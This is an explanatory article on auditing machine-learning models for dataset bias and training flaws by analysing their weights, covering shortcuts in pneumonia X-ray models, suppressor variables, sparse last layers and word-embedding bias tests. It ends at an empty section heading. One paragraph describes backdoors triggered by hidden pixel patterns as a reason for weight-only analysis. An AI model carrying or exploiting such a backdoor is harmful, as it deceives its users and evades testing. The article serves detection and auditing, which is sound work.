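# Finding dataset biases and training flaws by analysing a model's weights

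## How training leaves traces in a model's weights

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers called weights, or parameters. Training is an automatic procedure that runs the program on a collection of examples, the training data, and adjusts the weights until the program's answers are good enough. The weights then stay fixed while the model is in use. Because both the data and the procedure shape the weights, a bias in the data or a flaw in the procedure may leave a trace in them. Analysing the weights means looking for these traces, in models that range from formulas with a dozen coefficients to language models with billions.

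In a small formula, each weight belongs to a named quantity, such as a patient's age, but this isn't true of larger models. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used an image classifier with 6,963,081 weights, almost none of which stand for anything a doctor would recognise.

### Weights, activations and outputs

Most current image classifiers and language models are neural networks, which compute in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result, called an activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same. The last layer produces the output, such as a probability of pneumonia.

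In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare a neural network to a compiled computer program, in which the weights are the machine instructions and the neurons are roughly the variables. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but working out what a weight operates on is much harder, because the file doesn't describe what neurons deep inside the network represent. This complicates any claim that readable weights make a model accountable.

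Training usually starts from random weights. The standard procedure, gradient descent, takes an example, compares the model's output with the correct answer (the label) and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which gives for every weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and moves each weight a small step the other way. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, write one step as

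$$w_{t+1} - w_t = -\eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t, z_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the list of weights at step $t$, $z_t$ the example, $\nabla \ell$ the gradient of the loss, and $\eta_t$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice the procedure takes a group of examples at a time and averages their gradients.

The finished weights are therefore the starting weights plus a long sum of small contributions from the training examples. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that if each step uses a single example, every change in the weights can be attributed to exactly one example. If a step uses several examples, dividing the change among them requires a convention, such as giving each one equal credit.

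### A hospital tag on a hundred scans

The sum is easy to follow in a logistic classifier, one of the simplest models that gradient descent can train. The classifier multiplies each feature of a scan by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the total $s$ into a probability of illness, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A total of zero gives a probability of 0.5.

Suppose there are 100 chest scans, 50 from ill patients and 50 from healthy ones. One feature is 1 if a hospital's tag is visible in the corner of the scan and 0 otherwise. Most of the ill patients happened to go to the hospital that uses the tag, so it appears on 45 of their scans and on 5 of the healthy patients' scans.

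All weights start at zero, and the classifier gives every scan a probability of 0.5. For this kind of model the gradient takes a simple form: each example pushes a feature's weight by the learning rate times (label − predicted probability) times the feature's value, where the label is 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. Each of the 45 tagged ill scans contributes +0.5, each of the 5 tagged healthy scans contributes −0.5, and the untagged scans contribute nothing because their feature value is zero. The average over all 100 scans is

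$$\frac{45 \times 0.5 - 5 \times 0.5}{100} = 0.2$$

so the first update raises the tag's weight by 0.2 times the learning rate. A feature that occurs on 30 ill and 30 healthy scans gets +15 and −15, and its weight does not move. (This holds for the first update. Afterwards the predictions differ from scan to scan, and such a weight can drift for a while.) A real sign of disease, say a shadow on the lung that shows on 40 ill and 10 healthy scans, gets 0.15. The tag has already overtaken it.

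If the tag were the only feature, further updates would bring its weight to about 4.39 and the constant to about −2.20. The classifier would then assign a probability of illness of 0.9 to a tagged scan and 0.1 to an untagged one, matching the shares of ill patients in the two groups. The weights preserve these shares but lose nearly everything else about the data, including the number of scans, since a thousand scans in the same proportions would produce the same two values.

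The trace also shrinks as the imbalance shrinks. The first push is only 0.01 when the tag is on 26 ill and 24 healthy scans. Serna, Morales and Fierrez (2026) observed a similar pattern in neural networks in *Unraveling Machine Behavior by Multi-Level Bias Analysis and Detection*. They trained and evaluated more than 127,000 models with different kinds and degrees of bias, and their detectors lost accuracy smoothly as the training data approached balance.

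### Faults in the data and faults in the procedure

A *dataset bias* is a systematic difference between the training data and the population or task for which the model is meant. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of ImageNet, a widely used set of 1.2 million labelled images. About 45% of the images come from the United States and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on them recognises bridegrooms less well in pictures from India or Pakistan than in Western ones. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) shows that newer datasets are also biased. It describes a network that learned to tell which of three image datasets a picture came from. The network was right on more than 84% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. If the three datasets had been fair samples of the same population, it could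 not have done better than guessing.

A *collection artefact* is a pattern that comes from how somebody gathered the data, like the tag. Computer-vision researchers use a similar term, "capture bias", which *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) traces to the camera and to the photographer's habits of viewpoint and lighting. Artefacts can be hard for people to notice. At one hospital in the study by Zech and colleagues, the emergency department's scanners stored images with inverted colours, and a network could separate emergency scans from ward scans without error. The researchers saw the difference only after going through images by hand.

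A *training mistake* is a fault in the training procedure, and it can occur even when the data is flawless. A familiar example is overfitting, in which a model trains for so long on so few scans that its weights fit accidental details of individual images. The model then fails on new scans, even ones from the same hospital.

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the intended use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, because grass was a good predictor of "cow" in the training pictures. Biases and artefacts in the data make shortcuts possible, and gradient descent does nothing to prevent them. In a toy experiment by the same group, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of an image and moons in the other two corners.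 The network learned to classify the images by position and ignore shape, since position was enough to fit the training data.

The pneumonia study shows how much a shortcut can inflate a model's test score. Zech and colleagues trained a network on pooled X-rays from two hospital systems, where 34.2% and 1.2% of the scans were positive for pneumonia. They measured the chance that the network ranks a random positive scan above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems and 0.815 on scans from a third. Sorting the scans by hospital alone, without using the images, scored 0.861 on the test from the first two systems.

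The drop alone could have other causes, and the third system supplied only 39 positive scans. But the researchers also built training sets that differed only in how the disease was distributed between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on scans from those hospitals and 0.732 on scans from the third system. When the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%, the first score rose to 0.899 and the second fell to 0.641, which is strong evidence that the network was using the hospital's identity to predict the disease. It is less clear how the network recognised the hospital. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, responded to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but it could also identify the hospital from most other regions.

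### What one can ask of weights

Someone who has only the finished tag classifier, with its weight of 4.39, its constant of −2.20 and the feature names, could ask three different questions about these numbers.

The weights completely specify what the model computes. In this case, a tag multiplies the odds of illness by about 81. To infer the 0.9 and 0.1 in the training data, a reader also has to know that training ran to the end, because the same scans would have left a far smaller weight after a single update. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* that weights reflect the architecture and the course of the optimisation as well as the task, so an inference about data has to separate these influences.

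A weight alone does not show whether something went wrong in training. A true symptom with the same counts as the tag would have produced exactly the same weight. The tag's weight is a flaw because of a fact about hospitals, which the classifier does not contain. Even an obvious fault may have an unclear source. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers whose systems both perform badly for women. Women were missing from the smile detector's training data, so adding pictures of women fixes it. The hiring model was trained on human ratings that stood in for actual ability, so adding more data of the same kind does not help.

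*Weight-only analysis* draws conclusions from a model's weights and architecture without running the model on any input. *IFBiD* (Serna, DeAlcala and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to study bias in image classifiers. *Weight-assisted analysis* combines the weights with inputs, activations, outputs or outside data, and is often much stronger. For example, Garima and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the images in a training set, then ranked all the images by their estimated influence on training. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. But they had the training images and several copies of the weights saved during training, and an outsider with a downloaded model usually has neither.

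Models are usually checked on test data, which tend to come from the same source as the training data. Analysing a model without inputs avoids relying on data that may share the same bias. Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2017) give this problem as the motive for *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, since a high score proves little if the test images share the bias. In their example, a face classifier's score for "lipstick" hardly changed after they masked the mouth. Their method needs no test images but still runs the network on training images, so it counts as weight-assisted. In the tag example, a hundred more scans from the same hospitals would confirm the classifier's accuracy and hide its fault. Only scans from a third hospital would expose it, and someone would have to think of requesting them.

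A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels. A patch of ten by ten black or white pixels allows $2^{100}$ patterns, more than $10^{30}$, so testers who don't know the trigger will not find it by chance. The weights that produce the behaviour are in the model's file whether or not the trigger ever appears in an input. This is probably the best argument for analysing weights alone, although the information can be present without anyone being able to recognise it.

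### Swapping two neurons

A trace of training is harder to recognise once a model has hidden neurons, which sit between the inputs and the output. For example, a network might have two inputs, a lung shadow and a hospital tag, and two hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron passes on the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Neuron A has weight 1 for the shadow and 0 for the tag, and the output multiplies its activation by 2. Neuron B has weight 0 for the shadow and 3 for the tag, and the output multiplies its activation by 1. A scan with both features scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5.

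If B is listed before A, the output adds the same two products in the other order, so every scan keeps its score. But the stored weights change from (1, 0, 0, 3, 2, 1) to (0, 3, 1, 0, 1, 2), which differ in all six places. Reordering a layer's neurons in this way changes the list of weights but not what the network computes, a property called *permutation symmetry*.

This makes models harder to compare. Averaging the two lists place by place produces a third network, which scores a tag alone at 4.5, while both originals score it at 3. A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ equivalent orderings, and the counts for separate layers multiply together. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total at $10^{3498}$ for a network with three layers of 512 neurons. Chance at the start of training determines which ordering a model ends up with.

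Rescaling weights can also leave a network's output unchanged. In the small network, multiplying neuron B's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten changes no score, even though the weight on the tag goes from 3 to 30. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists several such symmetries, including a continuous family in the attention layers of transformers, the architecture of today's language models. A large weight inside a network is therefore weak evidence of anything unless one also looks at the weights that follow it.

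*Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (2020) reports an experiment on ten trained networks with the same architecture. The experiment measured how random changes to each network's weights affected a standard index of unequal treatment. A small fraction of the weights accounted for most of the bias, but that fraction differed from network to network, so an auditor who has found these weights in one model cannot expect to find them in the same places in another.

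Matching, which reorders one network's neurons to line up with another's, can undo part of the disorder. Ainsworth and colleagues match neurons by comparing either their activations on data or the weights alone. The weight-only version did about as well in their tests and ran much faster. Models without hidden neurons do not have this problem because their inputs keep their places. In the logistic classifier, the tag's weight is always the number stored next to the word "tag".

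## Weights attached to named features

Weights are easiest to interpret when their inputs have names, as in a formula that adds up points for a patient's age, pulse and medical history. Researchers found a well-known flaw involving pneumonia in one such formula.

### Asthma in a pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project at several institutions that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate system, which produced readable if-then rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than the general population.

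The rule matched the data, but it was dangerous because a hospital that followed it might have sent pneumonia patients with asthma home. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The data therefore showed how they fared with intensive care, but the project needed to know how they would fare without it.

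The neural networks had presumably learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers knew ways to correct this, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks contained. For example, the networks might also have learned that pregnancy lowers risk if pregnant women received unusually aggressive treatment. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could fix it by changing just one negative weight to zero or a positive number.

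Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained an *additive model*:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{46}(x_{46})$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and each $f_j$ is a curve that turns the value of one feature into points. One extra point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. In logistic regression, every curve is a straight line whose slope is that feature's weight. An additive model lets the curves bend, so the points for age can stay flat until 50 and climb steeply after 66. The researchers also added ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. The resulting model ranked patients slightly better than logistic regression, scoring 0.858 against 0.843 on the ranking measure that Zech and colleagues used.

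A doctor can look through the whole model as 56 graphs. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. Other graphs showed the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers in the 1990s project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph showed high risk at very low and very high rates, but hardly any change between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The dataset used 0 for the 91% of patients whose heart rate staff had not measured or had assumed to be normal.

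Caruana and colleagues describe repairing the asthma term by either deleting it or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They do not report testing a repaired model. Test data from the same hospitals would have been a poor way to judge the repair, since the flawed term probably improves the model's score on that data.

Anyone who has the model can see the negative asthma term without running it on any patients. As with the hospital tag, though, recognising the flaw takes outside knowledge, in this case of how hospitals treat asthma. The graphs also show jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86, and the researchers could not say whether the cause was retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or chance. They warn that the graphs show correlations, and that some would change if the model were retrained with a feature added or removed.

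### Weights that cancel noise

In the pneumonia data, asthma patients really did survive more often. But an input can get a large weight even if it has no relationship with the label at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, make this point with brain recordings. Suppose that sensor 1 picks up a signal of interest $s$ plus some noise $d$, such as the patient's heartbeat, and sensor 2 picks up only the noise:

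$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Subtracting the second reading from the first gives $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Someone who judged the sensors by the size of their weights would conclude that both are equally informative about the signal, although sensor 2's reading contains none of it. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor*.

An input that looks useless on its own can even get the larger weight. In another example, the first input alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the second has 0.04, but the best classifier gives the second input twice the weight of the first. Their weighted combination has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. The large weight is not a training flaw, since the classifier needs it to predict accurately.

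These examples are rather extreme because the second input measures the noise so well. Suppose the signal in the two-sensor case has variance 1 and the noise has variance 4. If sensor 2 adds its own error with variance 4, its best weight falls to half the size of sensor 1's, and if that error has variance 36, it falls to a tenth.

Suppressors matter for finding bias because a sensitive attribute can be one. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A model diagnoses more accurately if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a weight even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. This weight is not evidence that the training data linked sex to the disease, and deleting it would make the diagnoses worse.

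A suppressor can also look just like the asthma term. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a diabetes test for patients who have ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. Their blood glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this setup, breakfast has nothing to do with who has diabetes. If one works out the best possible classifier with Bayes' rule, it is a logistic one with a weight of 0.4 on glucose and −0.16 on carbohydrate, because a large breakfast accounts for part of a high reading. Taken at face value, the negative weight means that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. The asthma term was negative because of a real difference in survival, and the breakfast weight is negative without any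 difference in diabetes rates. Neither the sign nor the size of a weight tells these cases apart.

Haufe and colleagues offer a correction for linear models. It multiplies the list of weights $w$ by the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\Sigma_x$, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together, and divides by the variance of the model's output $\hat{s}$:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

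For the original two sensors, with signal variance 1 and noise variance 4, this gives

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output is $s$, with variance 1, so the division changes nothing. The corrected values place the signal in sensor 1 only. In a simulation with 64 sensors and 100 datasets, Haufe and colleagues compared the weights of a logistic classifier with the true pattern of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 for the raw weights and at least 0.96 after the correction. The raw weights were also very stable across datasets, so retraining on fresh data would not have shown that they were misleading.

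The correction requires the data's covariance matrix, which a model's file normally doesn't include, so weight-only analysis can't apply it. A developer could publish the matrix along with the weights, since calculating it requires inputs but no labels. Without it, the two weights in the sensor example support only the weak conclusion that the signal is present in at least one of the sensors. The weights still describe the model correctly. Its predictions will change if sensor 2 breaks, so an auditor who only wants to know whether a model uses an input can rely on the weight.

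Martin and Haufe point out that the correction amounts to examining the inputs one at a time, so it misses information that exists only in combinations. For example, if the label is 1 exactly when two coin tosses differ, neither toss alone predicts it. Their alternative requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and this generally cannot be worked out from the data. They also note that a 2025 paper extended the suppressor problem to additive models, so the pneumonia graphs are also subject to it. Another idea is to remove the correlations between the inputs before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) analyses several ways of doing this in a two-input example, where only partial regression removed the suppressor's influence.

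### Correlated inputs and regularisation

An input that predicts the label can still end up with almost any weight if another input carries the same information. If two columns of a dataset are identical, for example, weights of 4 and 0 give the same predictions as 2 and 2, or as 10 and −6. All three pairs fit the data equally well, so the training procedure determines which one the model learns.

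Training often includes *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss to prevent overfitting. The *ridge* penalty grows with the squares of the weights. For two identical inputs, it comes to 16 if the weights are 4 and 0, and to 8 if they are 2 and 2, so ridge divides the weight equally between them. The *lasso* penalty grows with the absolute values of the weights and comes to 4 in both cases. Lasso tends to set many weights to exactly zero, and when inputs are nearly identical it often keeps one and drops the other.

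When inputs are correlated, which one a model keeps may mean very little. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, simulated an outcome that depended directly on three inputs and trained additive models on those three. The average error was 0.528, and it rose only to 0.539 when they replaced one of the three with a correlated input. A researcher judging by accuracy alone could easily choose the wrong set of inputs.

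Both penalties can hide a bias. If a hospital marked its scans in ten redundant ways, ridge would give each mark a tenth of the total weight, and perhaps none would stand out. Lasso could give ethnicity a weight of zero while a person's postcode carries much of the same information. Regularisation does not remove suppressors either. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, the correlation between the raw weights and the true pattern rose from 0.44 to 0.65 with lasso and 0.76 with ridge, still well below the corrected values.

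A simpler problem is that the size of a weight depends on the unit of its input. A weight of 0.12 per year of age becomes 0.01 per month, with no change in the predictions. Comparing the sizes of two weights requires knowing how much each input typically varies, which is again a fact about the data.

### The last layer of a deep network

Most deep classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers $h$, the learned features, and the last layer stores a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each class $c$. The score of a class is the weighted sum of the features plus the constant, $w_c \cdot h + b_c$. The last layer is therefore a linear model like those discussed above, except that its inputs have no names and there are far more of them. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 2,048 features, so its last layer has about two million weights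 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, reduced the number of features used for each class. They kept the earlier layers of a trained network and fitted a new last layer to its features, using a mixture of the ridge and lasso penalties. A stronger penalty sets more weights to zero. They tried a range of strengths and, from the layers with accuracy within 5% of the best, chose the one with the fewest nonzero weights. For ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough, and accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

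Their results show that picking out the largest weights in an ordinary last layer can mislead. One of their networks classified sentences as positive or negative with 91.5% accuracy. When the ordinary last layer could use only the five features with the largest weights, accuracy dropped to 53.1%, barely better than chance. When it could use everything except those five, accuracy was 91.3%. The sparse layer's accuracy was 90.4%, and its top five features alone were enough to reach that. The gap was smaller for images, but the ordinary layer's top features still gave only a partial account of how the network classified them.

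To learn what a feature responds to, Wong and colleagues looked at the words or image regions that activated it most, and generated artificial images that activated it strongly. Both techniques require running the network, and fitting the new layer requires data, so the whole method is weight-assisted.

The method found a flaw that remained after an earlier attempt at debiasing. Wong and colleagues examined two versions of BERT, a language model, that other researchers had trained to detect toxic comments. The first was already known to treat mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. In the sparse layer, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the words shown for its toxicity features. The second version was trained to remove this bias. It no longer treated identity words as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words for the features that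 indicate a harmless comment. When Wong and colleagues added "christianity" to the end of comments that this version had correctly classed as toxic, 74.4% of them changed to non-toxic. With the original last layer, 62.2% changed, so the sparse layer did not cause the flaw.

For ImageNet, the researchers paid online workers to describe what the images activating a feature had in common. The workers found, for example, that the network used chain-link fences to recognise ballplayers and water to recognise snorkels. Adding a fence or water to other pictures could make the sparse model classify them as ballplayers or snorkels, respectively.

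Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the model's behaviour. In each task, a worker saw pictures of five features that the model used for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and guessed which of three photos the model would rate highest for that class. Across 1,000 tasks, workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the ordinary one. Random guessing would give 33.3%. The sparse layer clearly helped, although predicting a model's behaviour is a different skill from noticing its errors.

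The method's weak point is probably the naming of the features. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested five popular techniques for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of photos. In the first set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of all the photos had it, and in the third none did. Only the first set made the watermark a useful shortcut. On the scale used for the pneumonia models, networks trained on that set scored 0.92 when the watermark still predicted the animal and 0.79 when it no longer did. Yet the techniques highlighted the watermark strongly in all the networks, including those that had never seen it in training. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut explained at most 3% of the variation in how strongly the techniques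 highlighted it.

Clark and colleagues studied whole classifiers and did not test Wong and colleagues' techniques, so their result doesn't apply directly to those techniques. But it suggests that a feature's name is only a guess until someone tests it by changing the input, as Wong and colleagues did with "christianity".

### Long vectors for common classes

In the last layer, the weights of each class form a vector whose length can be measured without naming the features. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. There is reason to expect longer vectors for classes with many more training examples than others. Researchers call a dataset *long-tailed* if it has a few common classes and many rare ones.

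The reason lies in the update rule from the hospital-tag example, which here applies to each class separately. An example pushes the vector of class $c$ by

$$\eta\,(t_c - p_c)\,h$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t_c$ is 1 for examples of class $c$ and 0 for all others, and $p_c$ is the predicted probability of that class. Suppose there are 1,000 photos in ten classes, with 400 cats, 40 owls and 70 photos in each of the other classes. To keep things simple, assume that every class activates one feature of its own, with the value 1, and that the weights start at zero. Every class then has a predicted probability of 0.1.

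Averaged over all the photos, the 400 cats raise the cat vector's weight on the cat feature by 400 × 0.9 / 1,000 = 0.36 times the learning rate. The 40 owls raise the owl vector's weight on the owl feature by only 0.036 times the learning rate. Photos of other classes lower each vector's weights on those classes' features. For example, the cats lower the owl vector's weight on the cat feature by 0.04 times the learning rate. After this first update, the cat vector's length is about 0.361 times the learning rate and the owl vector's is about 0.057 times, a ratio of more than six. When a photo activates both features equally, the classifier will score "cat" higher than "owl".

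Later updates tend to narrow the gap. Once the classifier gives most cat photos a high probability of being cats, $t_c - p_c$ is close to zero for those photos, and they barely change the weights. How much of the gap remains depends on the length of training, the regularisation and the features, which in a real network change along with the last layer.

Anyone with the weights file can calculate the lengths, so this test for class imbalance needs only the weights. But equal lengths do not prove that the dataset was balanced. Developers sometimes repeat rare examples so that the network sees each class equally often, which makes the first updates equal even if the dataset is imbalanced. Rescaling a feature can also change the lengths, and even their order, without changing the predictions. The test fails for a two-class classifier that starts from zero, because every example pushes the two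 vectors by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their lengths are always equal.

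## Word vectors and the social biases of text

Many language systems also have named weights at the input end of the network. The system stores a vector, called an embedding, for each word, and the file lists each word next to its numbers. From about 2013, developers often trained these vectors separately and published them for others to build on. Researchers soon began to search them for stereotypes from the training text.

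### Vectors learned from word counts

GloVe, a popular method, first counts how often each pair of words occurs close together in a body of text, or corpus. It gives every word $i$ a vector $w_i$, a second vector $u_i$ for its role as a neighbour of other words, and two constants, $b_i$ and $c_i$. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, give the loss as

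$$\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\,(w_i \cdot u_j + b_i + c_j - \log X_{ij})^2$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the count for words $i$ and $j$, and $f$ gives common pairs more influence. Training therefore adjusts the vectors until their products roughly match the logarithms of the counts.

Suppose "nurse" occurs 90 times near "she" and 30 times near "he", and "surgeon" has the opposite counts. If the fit is perfect, the constants cancel and

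$$(w_{\text{nurse}} - w_{\text{surgeon}}) \cdot (u_{\text{she}} - u_{\text{he}}) = \log\frac{90 \times 90}{30 \times 30} \approx 2.2$$

The two jobs must have different vectors because they appear near different words. As with the hospital tag, ten times as much text in the same proportions would give the same result.

In practice the fit is far from perfect, because a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce the counts for every possible neighbour. The vectors can only summarise the counts, so words with similar neighbours get vectors that point in similar directions, even if the words seldom occur together. This can make the vectors more informative than the counts. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers usually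 leave out what readers will assume. Even so, the vector for "nurse" is closer to the words for women.

The individual numbers in a vector have no labels, and rotating all the vectors together would change every number without changing any of the dot products. One can instead interpret the angles between vectors, usually measured by the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine ignores a vector's length, which carries a different kind of information.

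### The association test

Psychologists measure unconscious associations by timing people as they sort words. Most people are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, built a version of this test for vectors, the Word Embedding Association Test. It takes two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. The association of a word $w$ is its average cosine with the first attribute set minus its average cosine with the second:

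$$s(w) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}} \cos(w, a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}} \cos(w, b)$$

The effect size is the difference between the average associations of the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation over all the target words:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

As a small example, let "man" be (1, 0) and "woman" be (0, 1). The mathematical targets are "geometry" at (0.96, 0.28) and "algebra" at (0.8, 0.6), and the artistic targets are "poetry" at (0.6, 0.8) and "dance" at (0.28, 0.96). All the vectors have length 1, so each target's cosines with "man" and "woman" are its coordinates. The associations are 0.68 and 0.2 for the mathematical words and −0.2 and −0.68 for the artistic ones. The averages are 0.44 and −0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.50, so the effect size is 0.88 / 0.50 ≈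 1.76, out of a maximum of 2.

To check whether chance could explain a result, the test also divides the target words into two equal sets in every other possible way and counts how often the separation is larger. The toy result is weak evidence because four words allow only six divisions. Several of the real lists have two sets of eight words, which allow 12,870.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to published GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from the psychological studies and found every association they tested in the vectors. The table gives some of the results.

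| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size in people | Effect size in vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European-American / African-American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
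| Science / arts | Male / female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The two columns of effect sizes are not comparable, because one depends on variation between people and the other on variation between words. An effect size also doesn't measure absolute closeness. If all four associations in the toy example were 0.7 higher, every word would be closer to "man", but the effect size would still be 1.76. It would also stay the same if the associations were ten times smaller. The result for age therefore shows only that old people's names are less close to pleasant words, relative to unpleasant ones, than young people's names are. It does not show that old people's names are close to unpleasant words.

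The researchers also compared the vectors for 50 occupations with American employment statistics. The strength of an occupation's association with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of its workers who were women. The vectors thus contain facts about the labour market as well as attitudes, and an auditor cannot tell from the cosines alone which associations to call biases. An earlier draft of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), reports that all the tests also gave significant results on a second set of vectors, trained on Google News with a different method, word2vec.

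### Analogies with excluded answers

The best-known evidence of bias in embeddings comes from analogies. To solve "man is to king as woman is to what?", a program subtracts the vector for "man" from the one for "king", adds the one for "woman", and finds the word whose vector is nearest the result, which is "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues found that, with the Google News vectors, this method also answers "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" with "homemaker".

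They then generated analogies automatically by searching for pairs of words whose vector difference was parallel to that between "she" and "he". Ten online workers in the United States judged each of 150 pairs. At least half of the workers rated 72 pairs, such as queen and king, as appropriate, and 29, such as nurse and surgeon, as stereotypes.

The standard programs, however, cannot answer with a word from the question, so they could not have given the unbiased answer, which repeats the occupation. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed this restriction in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, the answer to the programmer analogy became "computer programmer", and "he is to doctor as she is to" gave "doctor" instead of "nurse".

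The restriction matters just as much for harmless analogies. Without it, accuracy on a standard set of questions fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program returned a word from the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". The step from "man" to "woman" is probably so short that adding it to another word's vector usually gives a result still closest to that word.

Automatic generation gives the researcher less control over the questions, but it cannot return the same word twice either, and its results depend on the size of the vocabulary and on how close the two words have to be. Nissim and colleagues got "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist" or "doctors" as the female counterpart of "doctor", depending on these settings. Bolukbasi and colleagues used only the 50,000 most frequent words, which excluded "gynecologist", ranked 51,839th. "Gynecologist" may appear because gynecologists'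 patients are women, which is not a stereotype about doctors.

Nissim and colleagues also describe a paper by Manzini and colleagues, who accidentally asked their questions the wrong way round in the first version. The paper reported that black is to criminal as caucasian is to police, when the vectors had produced the reverse. This suggests that people who expect a bias can find one in the candidate answers whatever the question was. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases, but they consider analogies a poor way to show it. The association test avoids this problem because it does not search for an answer.

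### From the vectors back to the text

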